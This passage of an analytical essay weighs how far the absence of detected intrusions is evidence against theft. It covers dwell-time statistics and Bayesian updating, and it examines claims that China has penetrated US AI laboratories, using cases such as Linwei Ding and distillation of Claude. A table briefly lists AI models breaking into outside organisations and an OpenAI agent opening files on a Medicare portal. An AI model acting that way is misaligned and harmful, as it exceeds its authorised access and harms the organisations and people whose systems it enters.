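CISA also noticed that the agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams that worked in familiar ways, and that a new team with new methods got past nearly all of their detection rules. A company that regularly catches its own testers has therefore measured its detection power only against those testers, and may have much less against anyone else.

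CISA and GAO reviewed very different organisations, and in both cases the defenders often had a record of the intruder that they did not read or did not recognise. Of the findings, this one applies most widely. Any company can check whether it has the same problem, for instance by picking an old alert and asking who looked at it.

### Dwell times and outside warnings

The best-known figures on dwell time, or how long intruders stay in a network, come from Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Mandia founded. In its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median for the firm's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs at foreign companies. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access to a network, the average was 393 days.

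The report also records how victims first learned of a break-in. In 52% of cases they found the evidence themselves, in 34% an outsider told them, and in 14% the attacker did, usually to demand a ransom. Spies don't demand ransoms, so the cases in which the attacker told the victim can be set aside here. In about 40% of the remaining cases, the victim learned of the intruder from an outsider rather than from its own staff, compared with half in 2024.

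Mandiant sells investigations and test break-ins and recommends more of both, and nobody outside the firm can check its cases. Its clients are also organisations that knew or suspected that something was wrong and could pay for help. These are reasons not to treat its percentages as figures for all companies, but the percentages are still of some use. For example, a firm trying to frighten people would be unlikely to invent a rise in dwell time from 11 to 14 days.

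A more serious limitation would affect even a perfectly neutral publisher. Dwell time can be calculated only for intrusions that someone has discovered, so the data leave out the rest. Suppose intruders break into 100 companies. Forty companies discover the intrusion after two weeks, ten discover it after a year and fifty never do. The median dwell time of the discovered intrusions is two weeks, yet 60 of the 100 intrusions lasted at least a year.

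The missing cases distort the other statistics too. In this example, if 26 of the 50 companies that discovered their intruders did so unaided, they would make up 52% of the known victims, as in Mandiant's figures, but only 26% of all victims.

Trends in the median time to detection are also hard to interpret. An intrusion that began in 2025 and goes undetected for three years can't appear in the figures until 2028. When investigators learn how to find a well-hidden program and uncover a batch of old intrusions, the median rises even though defenders have improved. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage and North Korean workers. That could mean there were more such intruders, or that companies found more of those who were already there.

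Correcting for this requires an estimate of how many intrusions remain hidden, and nobody can derive one from the dwell times of discovered intrusions. The published median may be the same whether half of all intrusions stay hidden forever or every intrusion is discovered within a year.

### How fast hidden intrusions come to light

Many intrusions come to light eventually, for example when a victim finds an old log entry, the police seize a server, or stolen material turns up for sale. If someone claims a theft took place three years ago and nothing has surfaced since, the lack of news is a null result.

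If half of the intrusions still hidden are discovered each year, an eighth will remain hidden after three years. By Bayes' rule, three years without news should cut the odds of the claimed theft to an eighth of what they were. Someone who first thought the theft 40% likely should now think it about 8% likely.

The half is an invented figure, and the calculation makes several other assumptions:

- Every hidden intrusion has the same chance of surfacing.
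- That chance stays the same however old the intrusion is.
- Whoever discovers an intrusion makes it public.

None of these assumptions is quite true. Suppose half of the intruders are careless and have a 90% chance of surfacing each year, while the other half are careful and have a 10% chance. Half of all the intrusions surface in the first year, the same as if each had a 50% chance. But after three years 36% are still hidden instead of 12.5%, and nearly all of those belong to the careful group. Old intrusions are also harder to find because logs disappear within months, though defectors and captured documents may reveal one decades later. And many companies don't disclose a break-in unless the law requires it.

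The result changes most if some intrusions never surface. If a share u of them never will, and half of the others surface each year, the share still hidden after t years is:

u + (1 − u) × (1/2)^t

| Years without news | Still hidden if all surface eventually | Still hidden if 20% never surface | Still hidden if 50% never surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 63% |
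| 3 | 12.5% | 30% | 56% |
| 5 | 3% | 23% | 52% |

If 20% of these intrusions never surface, the person who began at 40% should be at about 17% after three years of silence, or at about 27% if half never surface. Most of the drop comes early in both cases, because further silence makes little difference once the intrusions that were going to surface have done so. She can then reasonably keep a suspicion that no longer shrinks, but it should be smaller than the one she started with unless she thinks no intrusion of this kind ever surfaces.

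That last belief is hard to hold after SolarWinds, the Microsoft key and Volt Typhoon, because capable states were caught in all three. These may have been the less careful operations, and some of the best ones are probably still hidden. But she would need a separate reason to think that the theft she has in mind is one of them.

The date of the claimed theft also matters. If the theft happened last month, at this rate the lack of news should lower a 40% belief only to about 39%. So someone who keeps moving the date later can stay almost as confident for years.

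### Companies with "no evidence of access"

It is equally a mistake to treat every search that finds nothing as reassuring. After an incident, companies often announce that they have no evidence that anyone accessed their customers' data or their own secrets. That statement can be true whether the company thoroughly searched complete records or kept no records at all.

In June 2023, Storm-0558 was reading the US Commerce Department's email, but the department had not bought the Microsoft licence that included a detailed log. When Microsoft turned the log on, it recorded only activity from then on. Microsoft first told the department that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, and records it supplied later showed that they had been there since 6 June. Without Microsoft's warning, the department could truthfully have said that it had no evidence of access. The British victims also lacked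 the log, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about the intruders' earlier activity.

Missing logs weaken the evidence from a search that finds nothing. Suppose a company keeps its logs for 90 days and wants to know whether someone stole a file in the past year. If the theft was equally likely on any day, there is about a 25% chance that the logs cover the day it happened. If investigators would recognise the theft in those logs 80% of the time, the search has only a 20% chance of detecting it, and finding nothing cuts the odds of a theft by a fifth. If the suspected theft happened more than 90 days ago, the search can't detect it, so finding nothing is no evidence against it.

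Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. In the BRICKSTORM cases, intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days, and Mandiant found that companies with 90-day logs could not work out how the intruders had first got in. Some intruders also cleared the logs. A company without the relevant logs may have to assume the worst and disclose it, so keeping better records is in its own interest.

Some organisations are confident without having searched. Many weapons programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Officials at one defence agency could not point to any test results and instead listed the security controls they had installed. But the test teams had routinely defeated such controls because people had set them up badly.

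Even a big, expensive investigation can leave the same gap. After Storm-0558 stole Microsoft's 2016 key, the company could not say whether the group had taken others too. The Cyber Safety Review Board rightly treated that as an open question, since Microsoft's search had failed to find even the known theft. But nobody had seen the group use another key, which was some evidence that it didn't have one.

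FireEye made a better statement of this kind. Its intruders had stolen the tools it used to test customers' defences, and Mandia told Congress in February 2021 that the company had seen no evidence of anyone using them. By then FireEye had published more than 500 countermeasures for security staff elsewhere to use, and others in the industry were also watching for the tools. If criminals had begun to use them widely, somebody would probably have noticed within those three months. But if a spy agency had used one of them once, against a target without the countermeasures, FireEye would have been much less likely to hear about it.

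## The claim that American AI laboratories are already penetrated

FireEye and the State Department each had an alert to investigate. Most people who say that China has penetrated America's frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have no such sign of an intrusion. They argue from the laboratories' poor security, the strength of Chinese intelligence and what insiders have told them. They worry about the theft of model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished training methods, which one expert can explain to another in a conversation.

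### Andreessen's "nightly downloads"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the claim on X in March 2024, during an argument with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024), the argument began when Andreessen accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open-source AI, and Khosla asked whether Andreessen would open source the Manhattan Project.

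Andreessen took up the comparison between AI and atomic technology in 1943 "for discussion". If it held, he argued, the laboratories should have had strict vetting, constant surveillance and armed guards. He wrote that they instead had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and that a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. He assumed that "all such American AI labs are fully penetrated" and that China was getting "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code right now".

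Andreessen offered no evidence of a download, and he was arguing against closed models. In the same exchange he wrote that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized", then made clear that he didn't want this, according to *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* (Hetzner, 2024). He was showing where he thought Khosla's comparison led, and his follow-up post began, "Of course every part of this is absurd." It is unclear whether "every part" included the nightly downloads, because the reasons Confino quotes are that AI is maths, that anyone should be free to work on it and that governments should not take over AI companies. Andreessen could believe all of these and still think China had penetrated the laboratories.

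Elon Musk replied that it would "certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP", which is a claim about what a state could do. Two years later, Andreessen's business partner Horowitz made a similar argument in *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America’s Future* (2026), saying that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion". The assumption that China gets everything anyway is convenient for people who favour open models, because it implies that closing a model withholds it only from everybody else.

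### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quoted Andreessen's passage for nearly the opposite purpose, in a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* arguing that the laboratories need far more secrecy. He left out the post that called the passage absurd. He wrote that the laboratories were "basically handing the key secrets for AGI to the CCP on a silver platter". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly a machine as capable as a person at most mental work, and the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.

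Aschenbrenner mainly predicted that the laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP within 12 to 24 months. This is hard to reconcile with the passage he quoted, since a thief who already downloads everything each night would have the breakthroughs as soon as anyone wrote them down. He also thought the CCP "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it had not fully grasped how important AGI would be and so was not yet using its most extreme methods. He thought the laboratories could protect their secrets, and pointed out that some trading firms protect secrets an employee could give away in an hour.

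Unlike Warren's warning about sabotage, this forecast had a deadline, which passed in June 2026. But Aschenbrenner did not say which breakthroughs he meant or how anyone would learn that they had leaked. If a Chinese company starts using a method that an American laboratory kept secret, it may have stolen the method or worked it out for itself.

### Gladstone's "almost certainly"

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the fullest case for the claim. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI security. They spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators.

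The paper's summary states, "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated." Later, the paper says "we should assume" that the Chinese government knows all the algorithmic secrets of every American AI laboratory and has passed them to China's leading AI companies. The conclusion states without qualification that China is "already spying on all our top labs".

The brothers don't define "penetrated". It could mean that one researcher passes on gossip, that a hacker controls an employee's laptop, or that somebody copies every new model. Gossip is far more likely than copying, so a reader can accept the claim in its weakest sense without accepting Andreessen's claim of nightly downloads. Comey's use of "hacked" was ambiguous in the same way.

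The published text has many redactions. The brothers told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that the unredacted version had circulated inside the White House. They may therefore have better evidence than they published, but other readers can assess only the public version.

### Known flaws and attempted intrusions

A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws in the company's security. One could give people access to the weights of its most valuable model. The other, he believed, would have let any employee copy weights from the company's servers undetected. He said both had gone unaddressed for months after they were reported, and he did not know whether OpenAI had since fixed them.

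This testimony is useful because the researcher described particular flaws that he knew about. If he was right, the absence of an alarm during those months was hardly any evidence that the weights were safe. But the flaws don't show that anyone took the weights, just as Hudson's prototype of a server implant didn't show that anyone had planted one.

Known attempts are better evidence of what China wants. Harris and Harris cite a Chinese hacking group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. Google's threat researchers have also reported that hackers increasingly go after AI models and source code, according to CNN's September 2026 story *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. These attempts show that the laboratories are targets and that defenders notice some of the attacks, but not what share of the unnoticed ones succeed.

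### Confirmed and reported thefts

Among the confirmed thefts in the Gladstone report, a former Google engineer took trade secrets for Chinese firms, and Chinese hackers stole a Microsoft signing key. The brothers introduce these cases with the words "These concerns were justified". But one of the concerns was insiders' claim that states were regularly stealing model weights, and in none of the cases were weights stolen. The brothers also write that the key gave the hackers "full access to encrypted sensitive data from cloud servers", whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board described the hackers using it to read email.

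These cases show that China has obtained secrets from companies that build or host AI models. They make another theft more likely, especially one by an employee, but they don't prove that every laboratory has lost its secrets.

The insiders' claim would show much more if it were true. According to Harris and Harris, they said the weights of leading models were "being regularly stolen by nation-state actors" some time before early 2024. Somebody must have noticed several thefts to know that they were regular, so there should be dates, model names and staff who investigated. Someone who relies on this claim can't also say that the thieves were too skilled to leave any trace.

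The brothers do not say what these insiders had seen. One researcher told them of a running joke that his laboratory was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was "probably" spying on all its work. The joke shows that staff had little faith in its security. If the others were also guessing, "regularly stolen" is much stronger than their evidence supports.

A former senior intelligence official was more specific. He said that, in non-public cases, China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely accessible to university students in China. Google could check this by comparing what the students had with its own unpublished work, and many people should have seen the material if it circulated widely. The brothers also told Perrigo that they had learned of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. The published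 account doesn't identify the company, the thief or the stolen material.

### Experts, capability and motive

A former defence official with long counterintelligence experience told Harris and Harris that the CCP had almost certainly severely penetrated all the laboratories. A former executive at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American military, was more cautious and spoke of how compromised one laboratory "might be". A former OpenAI researcher said the company's leaders knew that the CCP had "probably" penetrated it, but he stressed that he was guessing what they thought.

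Counterintelligence officials know how China has got into other companies, and they may have seen classified evidence about the AI laboratories. Their judgment deserves some weight even when they can't explain it. But the report doesn't say whether any of them had examined a laboratory's network. An official who knew only the general pattern might say the laboratories were penetrated whether or not it was true. Suppose he would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Someone who thought penetration was 50% likely should then raise that estimate to 60% after hearing his opinion. A second official who had learned from the same cases would add less evidence, a problem that also affected Bloomberg's 17 sources on Supermicro.

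The Washington Times reported in May 2025 that Gladstone had "uncovered" that the laboratories were "almost certainly" penetrated. The word "uncovered" makes an expert judgment sound like a discovery.

The most general argument is based on capability and motive. *Situational Awareness* lists what intelligence agencies have done elsewhere, such as breaking into a chosen iPhone using only its phone number. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Perrigo that criminal gangs had obtained Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable.

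Team B reasoned in much the same way when it inferred from Soviet priorities and spending that the Soviets had a submarine detector nobody had seen. The argument about AI laboratories is stronger, because Chinese hackers have repeatedly got into well-defended networks, while nobody knew whether the Soviet methods could work across an ocean. It supports a high probability that China has had some success, but it doesn't show which laboratories China got into or what it took.

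Harris and Harris add an argument about staff. A senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at frontier laboratories were born abroad and that many are Chinese nationals. The report describes how Chinese security services pressure people through their relatives in China. This shows that China could coerce some employees, but not how many it has coerced. Warren's maps similarly showed who lived near a bridge, but not what those people intended.

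Some of the report's best evidence is firsthand and doesn't depend on anyone's nationality. The brothers say that in 2020, when they were independent researchers, they were already receiving updates on the laboratories' unpublished training runs, and that such leaks remain very common. If two outsiders could learn that much from gossip, a foreign intelligence service could probably learn more. This strongly supports the claim that some algorithmic secrets get out, but it is weak evidence that weights do, because people can't pass those on in conversation.

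### Where the report comes close to arguing from silence

The public text of the Gladstone report never argues that an intruder must be skilled because a search found nothing. It doesn't discuss the results of any search for intruders at a laboratory. It would therefore be wrong to accuse the brothers of Warren's mistake, although a few passages are close enough to it to be worth checking.

Much of the equipment for data centres comes from China. Harris and Harris predict that delivery times will "lengthen mysteriously" and say this will be a sign that China is quietly diverting parts to its own projects. They add that a clever China would "never announce these diversions as a policy", and that Americans would blame the delays on high demand or shipping problems.

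The brothers treat delivery delays, not the missing announcement, as evidence of diversion. They predicted that delivery times would lengthen, so the claim can be tested, and unchanged delivery times would count against it. But longer delays are only weak evidence of diversion, because many of these parts are already on back-order for years, according to the report. Suppose delays would lengthen 95% of the time if China were diverting parts, and 80% of the time if it were not, because everyone is building data centres at once. Longer delays would then multiply the odds of diversion by only about 1.2. A better test would be whether American buyers wait longer than buyers elsewhere for the same Chinese parts.

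In a note about the two flaws at OpenAI, the brothers reason from a leak, which is a positive observation, rather than from an absence of detected intrusions. They say that if news of the flaws "worked its way to us", adversaries such as the CCP were likely aware of them too. But the brothers heard about the flaws from a former employee during an investigation of laboratory security, and someone willing to warn advisers to his own government may never speak to a Chinese spy. One of the flaws was also in the company's internal documents and chat channels, where an agent inside OpenAI could have read about it. That is plausible, but it assumes that China already had somebody inside, so it can't help show that it did. China could also have known about a flaw without using it.

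The report also discusses TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. The brothers think infiltrating TSMC must be one of the CCP's highest priorities, and they warn against planning as if the attempt had failed. That is sensible advice for planners, but the importance of a goal doesn't show that anyone has achieved it, and the warning doesn't include an estimate of how likely it is that China has succeeded.

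### Assuming a theft and believing in one

Andreessen wrote of his "assumption", and the Gladstone report says what "we should assume", but people often have good reason to act as if something were true while thinking it unlikely. Suppose a laboratory could spend $10 million on new passwords, new hardware and tighter access, and so avoid a $1 billion loss if a thief already had its old passwords. The spending is worthwhile if the chance that a thief has them is above 1%. The security chief can therefore tell her staff to assume the passwords have been stolen, even if she thinks they are probably safe.

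Harris and Harris seem to mean more than this. They call their assumption an "assessment" and support it by saying the secrets "clearly aren't hard for them to steal". They also write that until America secures the laboratories "there is no lead for us to lose", which would follow only if China really had the secrets.

The difference matters because some precautions are dangerous. If China doesn't have the passwords, changing them only wastes some money. But the report also recommends degrading Chinese AI projects, which it admits risks escalation. A government considering sabotage needs an accurate estimate of what China has taken, since an exaggerated one could lead to conflict.

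### A high prior and weak detection

Someone can argue that the laboratories are penetrated without using the absence of detected intrusions as evidence. She can argue that China has very strong reasons to get in and has got into comparable companies, and that the laboratories have poor security. Thousands of people know the most important secrets, according to *Situational Awareness*. If 1,000 of them each had a 0.2% chance of passing something to China in a given year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one did so would be about 86%. Hackers and compromised suppliers would further increase the chance of a leak.

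She can then argue that a laboratory would probably not notice a theft. An employee who describes a training method to a friend leaves no entry in a log, and the flaws at OpenAI might have hidden even the copying of weights. The lack of a detected theft should therefore lower her estimate only slightly. The table shows how detecting no theft changes different prior probabilities, assuming no false alarms.

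| Prior chance of penetration | After a null result, 10% detection power | 30% detection power | 60% detection power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 86% | 78% |
| 70% | 68% | 62% | 48% |
| 50% | 47% | 41% | 29% |

With a prior of 90%, she can remain very confident after a failed search that had a 30% chance of success, although the null result adds nothing to her confidence. This argument is sound, and it is the best reading of the Gladstone report.

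The dispute is then entirely about the prior, which depends on what she means by penetration. The 86% was the probability of at least one person passing on at least one thing. It doesn't support the claim that China knows *all* the algorithmic secrets, which would require sources close to every important project, and it supports the claim that China has the weights even less. The claim about weights needs its own prior and its own estimate of how likely defenders are to detect a theft. Copying a very large file out of a laboratory gives defenders more to notice than a conversation does, so detecting nothing should usually be stronger evidence against theft of the weights than against leaks of secrets.

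The claim is also harder to support because it covers "all of our frontier labs". If there were five laboratories, each with an independent 90% chance of having an intruder, the probability that all five had one would be 59%. To be 95% confident about all five, she would need to be about 99% confident about each. The chances are surely not independent, because the laboratories use similar software and hire from the same small group of people, so a method that works on one may work on the others. But their defences also differ. *Situational Awareness* suggests that Google DeepMind's security may be the best among them, while noting that the company placed itself at the lowest level of its own scale.

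### Replies to the claim

OpenAI told Perrigo that it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to", but that they "appear outdated" and do not reflect its current security. The company could have said this whether or not anyone had ever stolen its weights. Amazon and Apple took a much greater risk when they flatly denied finding Chinese chips. Better security would make a theft less likely now but would not undo an earlier one. The Gladstone report agrees that most laboratories have improved their security somewhat, but considers the improvement far too small.

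In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* said the commission had "threadbare evidence" for calling for a race to build AGI. If Beijing is not in such a race, the argument from motive is weaker, because Beijing has less reason to use its best spies on the laboratories. But it would still want commercially valuable technology, and its hackers have stolen plenty of that.

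Another reply is that the behavior of Chinese companies is some evidence that they lack the latest American weights. American agencies accuse them of distillation on a huge scale, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. A company that had the weights could run the American model itself and wouldn't need thousands of fake accounts to question it. Beijing might, however, hold stolen weights and not share them. Distillation is weaker evidence that the companies lack algorithmic secrets, since a company that knew all of them might still want the answers.

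Chinese progress is also poor evidence of theft, and Harris and Harris don't treat it as proof. They credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with three new techniques that made training more than ten times as efficient, and they call Chinese laboratories genuine contenders "even absent espionage".

### What Congress heard in 2026

Witnesses and lawmakers repeated the warnings throughout 2026. On 16 April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House Select Committee on China about an "illicit campaign" to acquire American AI capabilities. His institute's brief, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, lists direct theft separately from distillation and says Chinese developers have "avoided falling irrecoverably behind" through theft, subversion and sabotage. That is a stronger claim about Chinese progress than the Gladstone report makes, and it would need evidence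 that these companies could not have kept up on their own.

At another hearing of the same committee on 25 June, some witnesses said that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026) reported that lawmakers had warned that China was intensifying its efforts through espionage, cyber operations and investments. More effort makes success more likely, but none of these warnings identified a laboratory whose model weights had been stolen.

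On 21 July former officials spoke to the House Intelligence Committee. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". Ben Buchanan, who wrote the essay on exaggerated sophistication and later advised the Biden White House on AI, said counterintelligence targets now include private companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) presented these statements as warnings about targeting and reported no confirmed penetration.

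The government's most specific public accusations have been about distillation. In September, according to CNN, the FBI, the NSA and CISA named DeepSeek and Alibaba among the companies responsible and called distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development. China's embassy rejected the accusation, but it probably would have done so whether or not the accusation was true.

On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation of Chinese AI models. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on "capabilities extracted from American models". Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* explains that the alleged method was distillation, which doesn't require access to weights.

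As of late November 2026, no government or laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The silence of American agencies is modest evidence against such a theft, because they accused Chinese companies by name and might have announced a stolen model if they knew of one. But they might also have kept it secret to protect a source or a continuing investigation. The November report has a classified annex that could describe a confirmed theft, but like the unread thumb drives in the Clinton investigation, it is not evidence of a theft for anyone who doesn't know what it contains.

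## What AI companies have detected, how, and how late

Several AI companies have reported thefts and break-ins, though apparently none in which a state took a frontier model's weights. Some of these reports include dates, so outsiders can work out roughly how long the company took to notice. These delays are among the few public clues to how well AI companies can detect intrusions.

| Case | Began | Discovered | Discovered by |
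|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding copies Google's files | 21 May 2022 | About 29 December 2023 | Google |
| A hacker enters OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Not stated |
| Three Chinese companies distil Anthropic's Claude | Not stated | By February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Criminals take Mistral's code and reach two OpenAI employees' systems | Spring 2026 | By May 2026 | Not stated |
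| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | April 2026 | By July 2026 | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent opens files on a Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | About 9 July 2026 | Within days by the victim, by 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

### The engineer at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files from Google's network to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He copied the contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those, which prosecutors said helped him evade immediate detection. They counted more than 1,000 files, twice the number in the department's *Indictment*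 (2024) eleven months earlier.

Google monitored some transfers out of its network, logged employees' uploads to storage services, and compared where they scanned their badges with where they logged in. Its logs recorded Ding's uploads, but nobody at Google recognised them for 19 months.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, this time from China and to a second account. Google noticed within six days, and one of its investigators questioned him. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files or his roles at two Chinese start-ups. On about 29 December, three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of one of the start-ups at an investor conference in Beijing. Google then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads.

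The investigators who questioned Ding on 8 December either had not looked that far back or had missed what was there, which gave him three more weeks. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after he had signed the statement.

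Google could still find the earlier uploads because it had kept its logs. If it had kept them for only 90 days, as many companies do, a search on 29 December would have reached back only to the end of September, almost five months after the last of those uploads. Google would have found the December files and might well have concluded that Ding had taken nothing else.

If each of 1,000 uploads had an independent 0.5% chance of raising an alarm, Google would have missed all of them less than 1% of the time. Either the chance per upload was far smaller, or nearly all the uploads went undetected for the same reason. The second seems more likely, since Ding disguised all the files in the same way. A company that tested its monitoring with ordinary, undisguised files could have measured high detection power and still missed him.

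Ding's attempt to hide his trip might also have exposed him. A colleague scanned his badge at Google's office on three days in December while he was in China. If he logged in from China on the same days, comparing his badge and login locations should have raised an alarm, though prosecutors did not say whether it did.

Ding was easier to catch than a spy would be, because he needed investors and had to tell them who he was. An employee who hands documents to an intelligence officer has no reason to speak at a conference. If Ding had not spoken at one, Google might never have searched the old logs and might have treated the December uploads as a minor rule violation.

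In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he ruled that the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported a sentence of one day less than a year. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

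The case is therefore good evidence that an employee can copy AI secrets from a well-defended company for almost a year without anyone there noticing, but it is weaker evidence of a Chinese state operation. The stolen files described Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but prosecutors did not list model weights among them.

### Break-ins at OpenAI and Mistral

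In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technology, and took details of its design. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*, they saw no need to tell either because the hacker had taken no data about users or partners. The public found out in July 2024, when two people familiar with the incident told the New York Times.

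OpenAI thus took at most about four months to notice the break-in, and the public learned of it another 15 months later. During those 15 months, outsiders knew of no break-in only because the company had not disclosed it. An AI company's silence is therefore weaker evidence that no break-in occurred than a clean search by its own staff. An estimate of how long a theft could stay hidden has to include both the time a company takes to discover it and the time the company keeps the discovery to itself.

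Andreessen wrote about China's "nightly downloads" in March 2024, while the forum breach was still secret. He was right to think that OpenAI's security had failed, but the breach involved one hacker reading a forum, which doesn't support his claim that China was copying all the research and code each night. The breach does fit the weaker claim that algorithmic secrets leak, since employees would explain those secrets on a discussion forum.

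A later case came to light in May 2026, when a criminal group called TeamPCP offered nearly 450 collections of source code from Mistral, a French AI company, for $25,000 on a hacker forum. A spy would avoid such publicity. According to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026), the criminals had hidden password-stealing programs in widely used open-source software, and one of these got onto a Mistral developer's device. Mistral confirmed the break-in but said the stolen code was not from its core collections.

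The same attack reached the systems of two OpenAI employees who had access to a limited part of the company's source code. The thieves got login details for some of that code. Nobody was known to have used them in a new attack, but this was only mildly reassuring because OpenAI had discovered the theft only recently. But OpenAI also replaced the affected security certificates, which made any that the thieves held much less useful.

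Criminals who want to be paid have to announce what they took, so a theft like the one at Mistral is almost certain to come to light, however poor the victim's monitoring. Such cases therefore don't show how often companies notice thieves who keep the code for themselves.

### What the companies noticed about distillation

The largest numbers in the public record concern distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million questions and answers with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

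A single question from a distiller can look like any other customer's, so Anthropic relied on patterns across requests. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at a narrow ability such as coding. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent their questions at coordinated times. Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and used metadata to trace the DeepSeek activity to particular researchers. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own systems.

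Anthropic did not say when the campaigns began, so how long it took to detect them is unknown. It said it caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic considered seeing a campaign this early unprecedented, which suggests that it had usually discovered such campaigns later.

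Anthropic has an advantage against distillers that it lacks against most thieves, because a distiller must send questions to the model, and the service that runs the model can log them. Microsoft could likewise log Storm-0558's requests when the group read mail on its servers. But distillers are hard to tell from the many other people in China who use Claude without permission. Investigators for the House Foreign Affairs Committee found resold accounts on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where the top listings showed 50,000 transactions, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. Anthropic said that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests.

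Because of that mixing, Anthropic might count some ordinary customers' questions as distillation, or miss a distiller who spread his questions thinly enough among theirs. Anthropic also had reasons to publicise the campaigns. The three accused companies compete with it, and it used the findings to argue for tighter chip export controls, which it already supported. But tracing accounts to named researchers is much stronger evidence than a high volume of traffic from China, and the companies that saw the same activity could contradict Anthropic if it was wrong. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations.

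In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. Just Security counted three leading American developers, including OpenAI and Google, that reported large-scale extraction that month.

### Why distillation is not theft of weights

A distiller trains his own model on another model's answers. He never sees the other model's weights, and his model ends up with different weights. It may become very good at the tasks he asked about but remain worse than the original at others. Someone who steals the weights has the model itself. He can run it without an account and change it as he likes, and the company he took it from can't block him.

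Distillation and weight theft also require different kinds of access. A distiller needs accounts and can get them under false names or through a reseller. A thief has to reach the computers that hold the weights, or get help from someone who can. Anthropic could therefore be excellent at detecting distillers and poor at detecting weight theft, or the reverse, because its figures measure only its monitoring of customers.

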